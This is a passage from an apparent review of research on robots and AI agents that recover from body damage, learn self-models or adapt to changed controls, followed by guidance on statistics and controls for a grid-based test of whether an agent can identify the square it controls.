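Cully and colleagues tested the robot with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. The speed of a standard hand-designed gait fell from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. The robot typically found a new gait in 66 seconds, after eight trials. The median speed of the new gaits ranged from 0.17 metres per second with two legs missing to 0.24 with one leg shortened. A robot arm tested with 14 kinds of damage also recovered in less than two minutes, usually in less than 30 seconds.

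The robot does not diagnose its damage. After losing a leg, for example, it can settle on a gait that hardly uses that leg without representing the leg as missing. Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret's group later extended the approach so that a damaged robot could recover while continuing its task among obstacles.

### Re-estimating a body model

The robot can also update a model of its own body and use it to plan new movements. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) call this self-modelling in *On the origins of self-modeling* and define it as learning a predictive model of one's own dynamics.

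A four-legged robot at Cornell University recovered from damage this way in 2006. It had eight motorised joints and could sense how its body tilted, but at first it had no model of how its limbs fitted together. After each movement, its program produced 15 candidate models to explain the tilt readings. It then chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, much as an agent in the grid might choose the key with the highest expected information gain. After 16 movements, the program used the best model to design a way of walking.

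When part of a leg broke off, the robot kept its model of how the limbs were arranged and re-estimated their sizes. The broken leg was 9.7 centimetres long, and after 16 more movements the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 centimetres. Two versions that chose movements at random were off by 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres. The robot could then design a new gait for its damaged body.

This recovery depended on a good starting model. Before the damage, the robot found the right arrangement of limbs in only 13 of 30 attempts, and every damage experiment began with the best model from those attempts. The program also relied on a physics simulator, which, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out, requires knowledge of physics and mechanics.

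Kwiatkowski and colleagues instead trained a neural network self-model to predict a robot's movements from recordings of random motion. They then trained a policy inside this self-model and compared it with an ordinary learner given the same amount of data, using six simulated robots with different numbers of joints. With 1,000 recorded states, the self-model's advantage grew with the number of ways the robot could move, and this number accounted for 90% of the variation in the advantage. But with only six robots, other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

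Another reported result is a 3,000% improvement on a real robot with 12 joints. The ordinary learner never walked forward, so almost any successful gait would have produced a very large percentage.

A simulated robot that had learned to walk could reuse the same model to learn to jump, without collecting new data. This is the advantage of separating knowledge of the body from knowledge of the task, although the experiment changed the robot's goal and not its body.

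Hod Lipson of Columbia University, one of Kwiatkowski's co-authors, also worked on a robot arm that learned its shape from video. *A self-aware robot taught itself how to use its body* (Rao, 2022) reports that the arm watched itself through five cameras for about three hours. A neural network built a rough model of the arm's shape, and the arm used this model to touch a nearby sphere. The three hours are the time the arm took to learn its body from scratch, not to recover from damage. Rao suggests that a factory robot could use such a model to notice a malfunction and adjust its routine.

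The arm could make only four kinds of movement, and there was no second arm to confuse it with. In the grid, this would be like learning what the keys do after being told which square you control.

### Adapting in less than a second

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained a forward model to correct itself quickly. The model is a neural network with weights θ. At every step, the program adjusts the weights to fit the last M steps:

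θ′ = θ + ψ∇[(1/M) Σ log p_θ(next state | state, action)]

The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the recent movements more probable, and ψ sets the size of the change. The robot uses θ′ to plan its next action, then goes back to θ and repeats the calculation. Training chooses θ and ψ so that θ′, rather than θ, predicts the next few steps well. The trained model then needs very little new data to adjust. This kind of training is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn.

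In simulation, M was 32 steps for a two-legged runner and 16 for a four-legged "ant". The method performed better than the alternatives when a joint or leg stopped working mid-run. Nagabandi and colleagues also tested it on a small six-legged robot that lost a leg. With the method, the robot adjusted and followed its intended path, but it did much worse with an ordinary model that lacked this training. The two models performed about equally well on the surfaces used in training, so the method helped only when conditions changed.

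*Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) objects that a real fault may be too different from anything in the robot's training. In its experiments, the standard algorithms PPO and SAC performed better on comparable tasks than Nagabandi and colleagues' methods. But final performance doesn't measure speed of recovery, and a robot that eventually walks better may spend much longer unable to walk.

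In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) kept the weights of a four-legged robot's policy fixed after training. In simulation, they gave the policy eight numbers summarising 17 hidden facts, including the robot's load, the strength of its motors, the friction of the ground and the height of the terrain. They then trained another network to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. The real robot used these estimates because it had no access to the hidden facts.

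The simulated tests changed the conditions at random, about once every 100 steps on average, or once a second.

| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One cautious policy for all conditions | 62.4% |
| Direct estimates of the hidden facts | 56.5% |
| RMA without adaptation | 52.1% |
| Summary adjusted using 40,000 extra steps | 41.7% |

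Estimating the hidden facts directly worked much worse than estimating the summary. Kumar and colleagues explain that different conditions can have the same effect on the robot's movement. The robot doesn't need to distinguish conditions that call for the same action.

The summary combines facts about the robot with facts about the ground, so a robot can adapt well without distinguishing a change in itself from a change in its surroundings.

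The real robot carried up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, although it had trained with loads of only up to 6 kilograms. Without adaptation, it stopped moving forward at loads above 8 kilograms. With adaptation, it also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one run that the researchers examined, the summary changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed after the robot recovered its rhythm, so the robot had kept track of the new conditions and not just reacted to the slip.

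### New action sets for in-context learners

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that improve without changing their weights. The agent receives its earlier observations and actions as part of its input, called its context, and performs better as the context fills with useful information. In principle, such an agent could work out its new controls from what its last few presses did.

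An early system of this kind, Algorithm Distillation, learned by imitating records of another program improving. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, found that it did worse when they reordered its actions. Each of the network's outputs had become tied to a particular action. Adding reordered actions to the training data didn't help.

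Sinii and colleagues built a new version, Headless-AD, that can't rely on fixed outputs. At every training step, they gave each action a new random code. The network received a list of the available codes and had to work out from its context what each one did.

The researchers tested the network in a grid where each action was a sequence of three small moves, such as "up, up, left". Five possible moves, including standing still, made 125 sequences, and the network trained on 50 of them. It performed well when the researchers reordered those 50, replaced them with the other 75 or offered all 125. With the larger sets, it did better than versions of Algorithm Distillation trained specially for those sets.

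The agent always received the coordinates of its own body, so it had to learn only its controls. Each action kept the same code throughout a test. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) considers a stricter test, in which the controls change while the agent's context still contains actions from before the change. If "left" moves the agent left 20 times and then up three times, an agent that gave every press equal weight would wrongly conclude that "left" still moves it left. It has to recognise that the older evidence is out of date.

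According to the survey, tests that change only the reward or task miss this problem. If the agent has a predictive model, the survey suggests using the model's predictions to diagnose the problem. If the model still predicts the old movements after the agent has observed the new ones, the agent has failed to update. If the model predicts the new movements correctly but the agent still does badly, the problem probably lies in the agent's planning.

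*Vintix II* (2026) extends in-context learning to a wide range of control tasks, where actions are continuous quantities instead of separate keys. It reports that its agent adapts to new tasks and altered parameters, and does substantially better on unseen tasks than earlier systems. An altered parameter, such as a heavier limb, is more like a load or damage than a reordered keyboard.

### A familiar role for a new object

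Swapping bodies can also mean giving a familiar role to a different object. Pennisi, Budiono and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Flexible Role Binding in AI Agents*, studied this at New York University with a grid game based on *Baba Is You*. In some episodes the agent moves a white figure called Baba to a flag, and in others it moves the flag to Baba. Word blocks at the top of the grid give the roles, for example "Baba is you" and "flag is win".

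The agent used a convolutional neural network, which detects visual patterns and is common in programs that play Atari games. Pennisi and colleagues trained it with the goal in 60% of the grid's cells and tested it with the goal in the remaining cells. Both arrangements of roles appeared in training, so only the goal's location was new in the tests.

When the roles never changed, the agent finished 96% of test episodes within 20 steps. When Baba and the flag could swap roles, its best test score was 15%, compared with 22% for an agent that moved at random. One version succeeded in 95% of training episodes but only 4% of test episodes, which suggests that it had memorised the training grids. The part of the network that processed the picture contained no usable information about which object had which role.

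The placement of the goal may also have misled the agent. If the object it controlled could start anywhere, an object in a reserved cell was never the goal in training but always the goal in the test. An agent that had learned the training pattern would confuse the goal with the object it controlled in many test episodes.

Pennisi and colleagues then switched to training the network on examples of the best moves. It still failed, so trial-and-error learning wasn't the main difficulty. A coloured marker for each arrangement of roles raised the test score to 78%. With the original word blocks, adding irrelevant objects to the training grids raised the score to 67%, though training was unstable. These objects made memorisation harder and forced the network to use the rules. Adding random visual noise instead hardly helped.

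The study shows that this kind of network can attach a role to a different object when the clue is simple or the training is varied enough. But it isn't a self-identification test, because the agent can always read which object it controls from the word blocks. The examples never required the network to press a key just to see what moved.

### Practice before the change

Recovery times leave out how much each robot learned beforehand.

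| System | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2006 | 16 movements and about 260,000 simulated tests of body models | 16 movements and about 300,000 simulated tests |
| Cully and colleagues | 40 million simulated trials, about two weeks of computing | About a minute |
| Nagabandi and colleagues, real robot | About 90 minutes of random movement on three surfaces | Less than a second |
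| Kumar and colleagues | 1.2 billion simulated steps for the policy | Less than a second |

The robot built by Kumar and colleagues trained for the equivalent of about 140 days of simulated walking, at 100 time steps a second. The simulator had a 0.4% chance of changing the conditions at each time step, or nearly five million changes in total. When the real robot met a heavy load or a slippery floor, it could estimate the new conditions as it had done millions of times in simulation.

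Training with changes seems to help. Nagabandi and colleagues trained models of a simulated arm on equal amounts of data but with different ranges of pushing forces. The model trained with the widest range did best in the test, and the one trained without pushes did worst. But the training doesn't have to match the test exactly. Three models with intermediate ranges performed about equally well under a force outside their training, and the six-legged robot had never trained with a missing leg.

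Cully and colleagues' robot had prepared many different ways to walk, so it didn't need to practise with damage. Variety helps only if the network can use it. Reordering the actions in the training data did not help Algorithm Distillation, but random codes worked in a network designed for them.

Practice can even make an agent recover faster than the evidence justifies. Suppose an agent knows which square it controls and trains only on the 12 key mappings produced by an even number of swaps. After it presses two different keys, only two of the 24 possible mappings remain, and only one of them is among the 12. The agent can therefore learn to act as if it knew all four keys after two presses, although three are necessary in general. If it is then tested on the other 12 mappings, it will still decide after two presses, but it will have the two keys it hasn't pressed the wrong way round.

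## What success rates and adaptation speed show about a self-model

An agent may recover quickly only because it has practised similar changes, and it may score well because of a clue the experimenter overlooked. Neither result is evidence of a self-model until the experimenter knows how well a guesser and an ideal agent would do, and has tested the agent in conditions where different kinds of agent would behave differently.

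### What to measure

Suppose the experimenter asks the agent to name its square before any square reaches the goal. If the agent identifies its square in a fraction k of episodes and guesses among the four in the rest, its success rate is

s = k + (1 − k) × ¼

An agent that is right 70% of the time therefore identifies its square in 60% of episodes.

Chance is ¼ only if contingency is the only clue to which square is the avatar. To check this, the experimenter can adapt Kaneko and Tomonaga's disconnected trackball. She replays the movements of all four squares from an earlier episode while the agent presses keys that do nothing. If the agent varies its presses and still names the recorded avatar more than a quarter of the time, it is using some other clue. Its score here is then a better estimate of chance than ¼.

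To measure steps to identification, the experimenter asks the agent after every step which square it controls, and records the step from which every answer is right. The first right answer would be misleading, because an agent that guesses at random each time gets one within four steps on average. Episodes in which the agent never settles on the right square should count as "more than 30 steps". Leaving them out would make an agent look excellent even if it found its square quickly in three episodes and never in the other eighteen.

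An ideal agent needs two or three steps to identify its square when the other squares move at random. If a trained agent needs more, the experimenter can find out why by giving its presses and the squares' movements to a program that applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent identifies its square at step nine, the program identifies it at step seven, and an ideal agent choosing its own presses would have identified it at step three. Of the six excess steps, four come from uninformative presses and two from slow use of the evidence.

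Recovery time after an unannounced change should also be compared with an ideal agent's, because no agent could recover at once. Suppose the avatar obeys 90% of the time and the experimenter switches the agent's control from square C to square A. At each of the next three steps, A follows the agent's press and C doesn't. An ideal agent that expects a swap about once in a hundred steps still favours C by 11 to 1 after the first of these steps, because C may have failed to obey by chance. It favours A by about 2.5 to 1 after the second step and by nearly 70 to 1 after the third.

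If the agent still makes errors after that, the experimenter should look at which square it names. An agent that was guessing would name C in only a third of its wrong answers, so one that names C much more often has kept its old marker. After a change of controls, an agent that keeps pressing the old key for each direction has kept its old predictor instead.

The experimenter should record what the agent does as well as what it says. When Ziliotto and colleagues gave models a false statement about their colour, Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour at some point in 20 of 21 episodes but chose the right cube in only seven.

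### Fifteen successes in 21 trials

Suppose an agent names its square correctly in 15 of 21 trials with four equally likely candidates. Its observed success rate, p, is 71%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates for n trials:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), the range is 50% to 86%. The corresponding range for k, the share of episodes in which the agent identifies its square, is about one third to four fifths.

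A more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 52% to 91%. It relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees a good approximation only for large samples. As *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out, its interval has zero width when an agent always succeeds or always fails. For an agent with 21 successes in 21 trials, the formula gives a true rate of exactly 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 85% to 100%.

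Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated results with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the familiar "95%" interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the Wilson interval usually contains the true rate between 92.5% and 97.5% of the time, but only 89% of the time in an extreme case with 11 trials and a true rate of 95%.

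An agent guessing among four squares would get at least 15 out of 21 right in about one in 100,000 tests, so this agent is almost certainly not guessing that way. But if some clue had ruled out two of the squares, an agent guessing between the other two would do this well about 4% of the time.

Comparing two agents takes many more trials than showing that one agent does better than guessing. With 21 trials, a guesser gets ten or more right only 2% of the time, so ten is a reasonable pass mark, although an agent with a true success rate of 50% would still score below ten in a third of such tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 70% and 50%, an experimenter needs just over 90 trials with each agent. *VoLo* (2026) tested three versions of a robot system with 42 trials each and reported an interval for each version. The intervals overlapped heavily,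 so the paper did not claim that the versions differed.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. Ziliotto and colleagues ran 21 episodes per condition, seven with each of three random seeds. If the outcomes of runs with the same seed had a correlation of 0.2, the 21 episodes would provide only as much information as nine or ten independent ones. The interval for 15 successes would then widen to roughly 40% to 90%.

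With agents that learn, the bigger problem is that every episode may come from the same trained network. A thousand episodes would measure that network's performance precisely, but not how often the same training produces a network that performs similarly. To estimate that, the experimenter has to train several networks and compare them.

### Three agents that could pass

Three hypothetical agents could all do well in the basic grid. A *cue follower* picks its square by a cue other than contingency, such as a slightly different shade of red, a usual starting corner or a path that heads for the goal. A *fresh matcher* starts each episode with no estimate of which square it controls, compares every movement with its latest press, and forgets the answer when the episode ends. It always assumes the controls it learned in training. A *record keeper* keeps a record of its body, lag and controls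 from one episode to the next, and corrects whichever part turns out to be wrong.

The table predicts, from reasoning rather than data, how often each agent would name the right square. The predictions assume four identical squares, reliable controls and random test presses away from any walls. Every row except the one on cues also assumes that the experimenter has removed the cue.

| Condition | Cue follower | Fresh matcher | Record keeper |
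|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distractors, cue left in | High | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Plain distractors | 25% | Near 100%, in about 3 steps | Near 100%, in about 3 steps |
| Replays | 25% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Copies with their own randomness | 25% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Three copies that always press the same key as the agent | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A new, fixed delay | 25% | 25% | Recovers, and is faster in the next episode |
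| Every key remapped to a new direction | 25% | Near 0% | Recovers in about 6 presses, then needs about 3 in the next episode |
| Move to another square mid-episode | 25% | Rules out all four squares | Briefly names its old square, then recovers |

Replays and copies don't distinguish the fresh matcher from the record keeper, because both agents compare movements with current actions. Delays, remapping and swaps are better tests of whether an agent keeps a record of its body. Copies that always press the same key as the agent help check the experiment itself. No agent can beat 25% on that test by matching, so a higher score means that something in the experiment is leaking the answer.

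A score near 0% is more informative than one of 25%. It suggests that the agent compares its presses with movements but uses outdated controls, so it rejects its own square every time.

A more sophisticated fresh matcher could consider every possible lag and mapping anew in each episode. It would also recover from delays and remapping, so only its speed in later episodes would distinguish it from a record keeper. If the remapped controls stay the same across episodes, the fresh matcher would need about six presses every time, whereas the record keeper would need about three from the second episode on. Moving the agent to a new square after it has learned the new controls tests for the same difference, since a record keeper has to find only its body again.

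*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) suggests a further standard, which is to test self-knowledge on interventions the learner hasn't yet tried. The paper applies this to networks that interfere with their own parts and learn from the results. In the grid, an agent might press "left" and "up" and find that its square now responds two steps late. The experimenter could then ask when the square will respond to "down". To answer, the agent must have learned the lag as a property of its body, rather than only memorised what happened after each key.

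### Controls for other explanations

To rule out cue followers, the experimenter should shuffle the squares' appearance and starting positions in every episode, independently of which square the agent controls. This includes details that people wouldn't notice. If the program always draws the avatar last, for example, the avatar covers any square that shares its cell. If the agent receives a list of coordinates instead of a picture, the avatar mustn't always come first.

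An agent can also identify the avatar from how the squares move, without looking at its own presses, for example when the avatar heads for the goal while the others wander. Yoked distractors remove this clue. In psychology, a yoked animal receives the same events as another animal but has no influence over them. A yoked distractor in the grid replays the agent's own moves from an earlier episode with a similar start and the same goal. The replay is chosen so that the distractor turns as often and heads for the goal as directly as the avatar does.

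Reward can also reveal to the agent which square it controls. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 points whenever its own square gets closer to the goal, and receives its reward as an input. If only B gets closer and the reward arrives, the reward shows that the agent controls B. The experimenter should therefore give no reward, and keep every square out of the goal, until the agent has committed to an answer.

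Failures need a different control, because an agent may fail through poor memory, exploration, vision or steering. In a labelled-avatar condition, the experimenter teaches the agent that a white dot marks its square, then adds the dot to the otherwise unchanged task. An agent that still fails has a problem other than finding its body.

Suppose instead that the agent reaches the goal 95% of the time with the dot and 30% without it. If showing it all its past presses and pictures raises its success rate to 90%, the agent lacked memory. If that doesn't help, the experimenter can also choose the agent's first five presses at random. A large improvement would mean the agent wasn't exploring enough. If both kinds of help together make no difference, the agent probably isn't comparing its presses with the squares' movements.

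### A minimal self or sensorimotor matching?

Even with all these controls, people disagree about what success means. De Freitas and colleagues use a minimal definition of a self, under which an agent that reliably finds and tracks its square has a self, or at least something that plays the same role.

The opposing view is that such an agent only matches movements with sensations or commands. Researchers have had the same dispute about mirror tests for decades. Ziliotto and colleagues summarise it this way: an animal that passes may have a concept of itself, but it may also be matching what it sees to what it feels, using a learned association, or following a strategy that works only for that task. Heyes made this kind of objection to Gallup. Ziliotto and colleagues claim only a "functional capability" for the models that pass their test.

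Training makes the dispute harder to settle. One of the cited studies, by Chang and colleagues in 2017, reported that monkeys showed mirror self-recognition after learning a precise association between mirror images and the felt position of their bodies. Supporters of the matching view can argue that the monkeys needed only this association. But because the monkeys then recognised themselves spontaneously, supporters of the minimal self can argue that the association may have given them something more general.

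A short program that applies Bayes' rule would also pass the grid test, and many people think calling it a self goes too far. Defenders of the minimal definition can accept that the program counts as a self, since they don't claim that it has experiences or thinks about itself. To that extent, the two sides disagree about what should be called a "self", which test scores can't settle.

The two views should also differ on what the agent can do next. Once the agent has found its square, the experimenter could change the task without letting it press any more keys. She might ask the agent which square a falling block would hit if the agent stayed still, and whether that would affect its own score. If the agent uses what it has learned straight away, in a task it never trained on, it has more than a habit of steering whichever square responds. If it can use the information only to walk to the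 green cell, the matching view describes it better.

### Looking inside the network

Success on new histories of presses and movements is good evidence that the network stores something more compact than the right key for every possible history. A policy that stored all those keys could in principle behave perfectly without representing its body. But the four-square grid has about 66 million possible histories after three steps, even without counting different starting positions, so no agent could practise them all.

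The network need not keep that information in a separate part. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) finds that, across several kinds of task, network and training method, trained policies with memory settle into repeating cycles of internal activity. These cycles preserve relations between behaviours. Such activity could combine information about which square the agent controls with information about its position, goal and next move.

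Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, looked for a separate part of the network anyway. They reasoned that a robot's body stays the same while its tasks change, so whatever the network has learned about the body should stay the same too. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then turn on the spot, then hop, and repeated the cycle many times. Other robots practised only one behaviour for the same length of time.

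After each stage, the researchers gave the networks the same set of observations and grouped the artificial neurons that were active together. They called the largest group in each layer the "self" neurons and the rest the "task" neurons. They matched neurons across stages and measured how much each neuron's activity and its relations to other neurons had changed. In the robots that kept switching behaviours, the task neurons changed more than the self neurons, by an average of 17 percentage points. In the robots that only walked, the largest group was small and the difference was much weaker.

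When the researchers froze the self neurons while a robot learned its next behaviour, the robot performed better than when they froze an equal number of task neurons. Disabling the self neurons did more harm than disabling task neurons. Statistical support for these two results was 93% and 91% in the direct comparisons, below the usual 95% threshold, but it exceeded 99% in an analysis that ranked the results within each switch. The researchers also found a similar pattern of stable and changing neurons in a six-legged robot and a robot arm.

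This is better evidence than behaviour alone that a network can develop a stable, useful core without anyone designing one. It is weaker evidence that the core is a model of the body. The four-legged robot always walked on the same flat ground, under the same gravity, with the same format of observations, so a group of neurons that stayed stable could represent any of these rather than the body. Changing the body and the ground separately would test which. Neurons that represent the body should change when a leg gets longer, but not when the floor becomes slippery.

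The measure of stability may also favour large groups. In a group of 80 neurons with similar activity, each neuron has many close matches at the next stage, so the group can look stable even if individual neurons have changed roles. The main significance test treats 916 switches as independent, although they came from ten training runs. Its reported p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶ therefore greatly overstates the certainty of the difference, though the difference may well be real.

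Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call the stable group a minimal self because it persists through change and helps the same body act. They say this is not self-reflection or consciousness. In the grid's terms, the group would be closer to a predictor or a lasting record than to a marker, since the robot never had to choose its body from several.

A similar intervention could look for a marker in an agent that passes the grid test. The experimenter would first learn to read from the network's internal activity which square the agent treats as its own. Reading the pattern isn't enough, because a network can contain information it doesn't use, so she would then replace the pattern for C with the pattern for A. If the agent started steering as though it controlled A, with its information about the goal and the keys intact, the pattern would be a separable marker. If the agent's use of that other information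 broke down too, the information about which square it controls would be present but mixed in with the rest.

### What a failure tells a designer

If a designer wants a system without a self-model, a chance-level score over a few trials does little to show that the system lacks one. Five successes in 21 trials is about what guessing would produce, but it is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%. At that rate, the system could be identifying its square in more than a quarter of episodes. With 100 successes in 400 trials, the upper limit on that share falls to about 6%.

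If the system passes the labelled-avatar condition but fails even with help for memory and exploration, the designer has reasonable evidence that it doesn't use a marker in that task. She should also check that it had a reason to look for its body, for example by training a duplicate to pass. If a few dozen episodes are enough, the original was close to having the ability and might acquire it through further training or during use. If the duplicate still fails after millions of episodes, the limitation is probably more basic, though a different training method might overcome it.

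Failure is much weaker evidence that a system lacks other kinds of self-model. A walking robot could predict the movement of its own legs in detail and still fail the grid test because it had never needed to tell its body from another. A language model could fail because it sees badly, yet know that it is an AI system, that someone is testing it and that its answers affect what people do. A system can have this last kind of knowledge, which the proposal for a self-unaware oracle was meant to exclude, without being able to find a red square.
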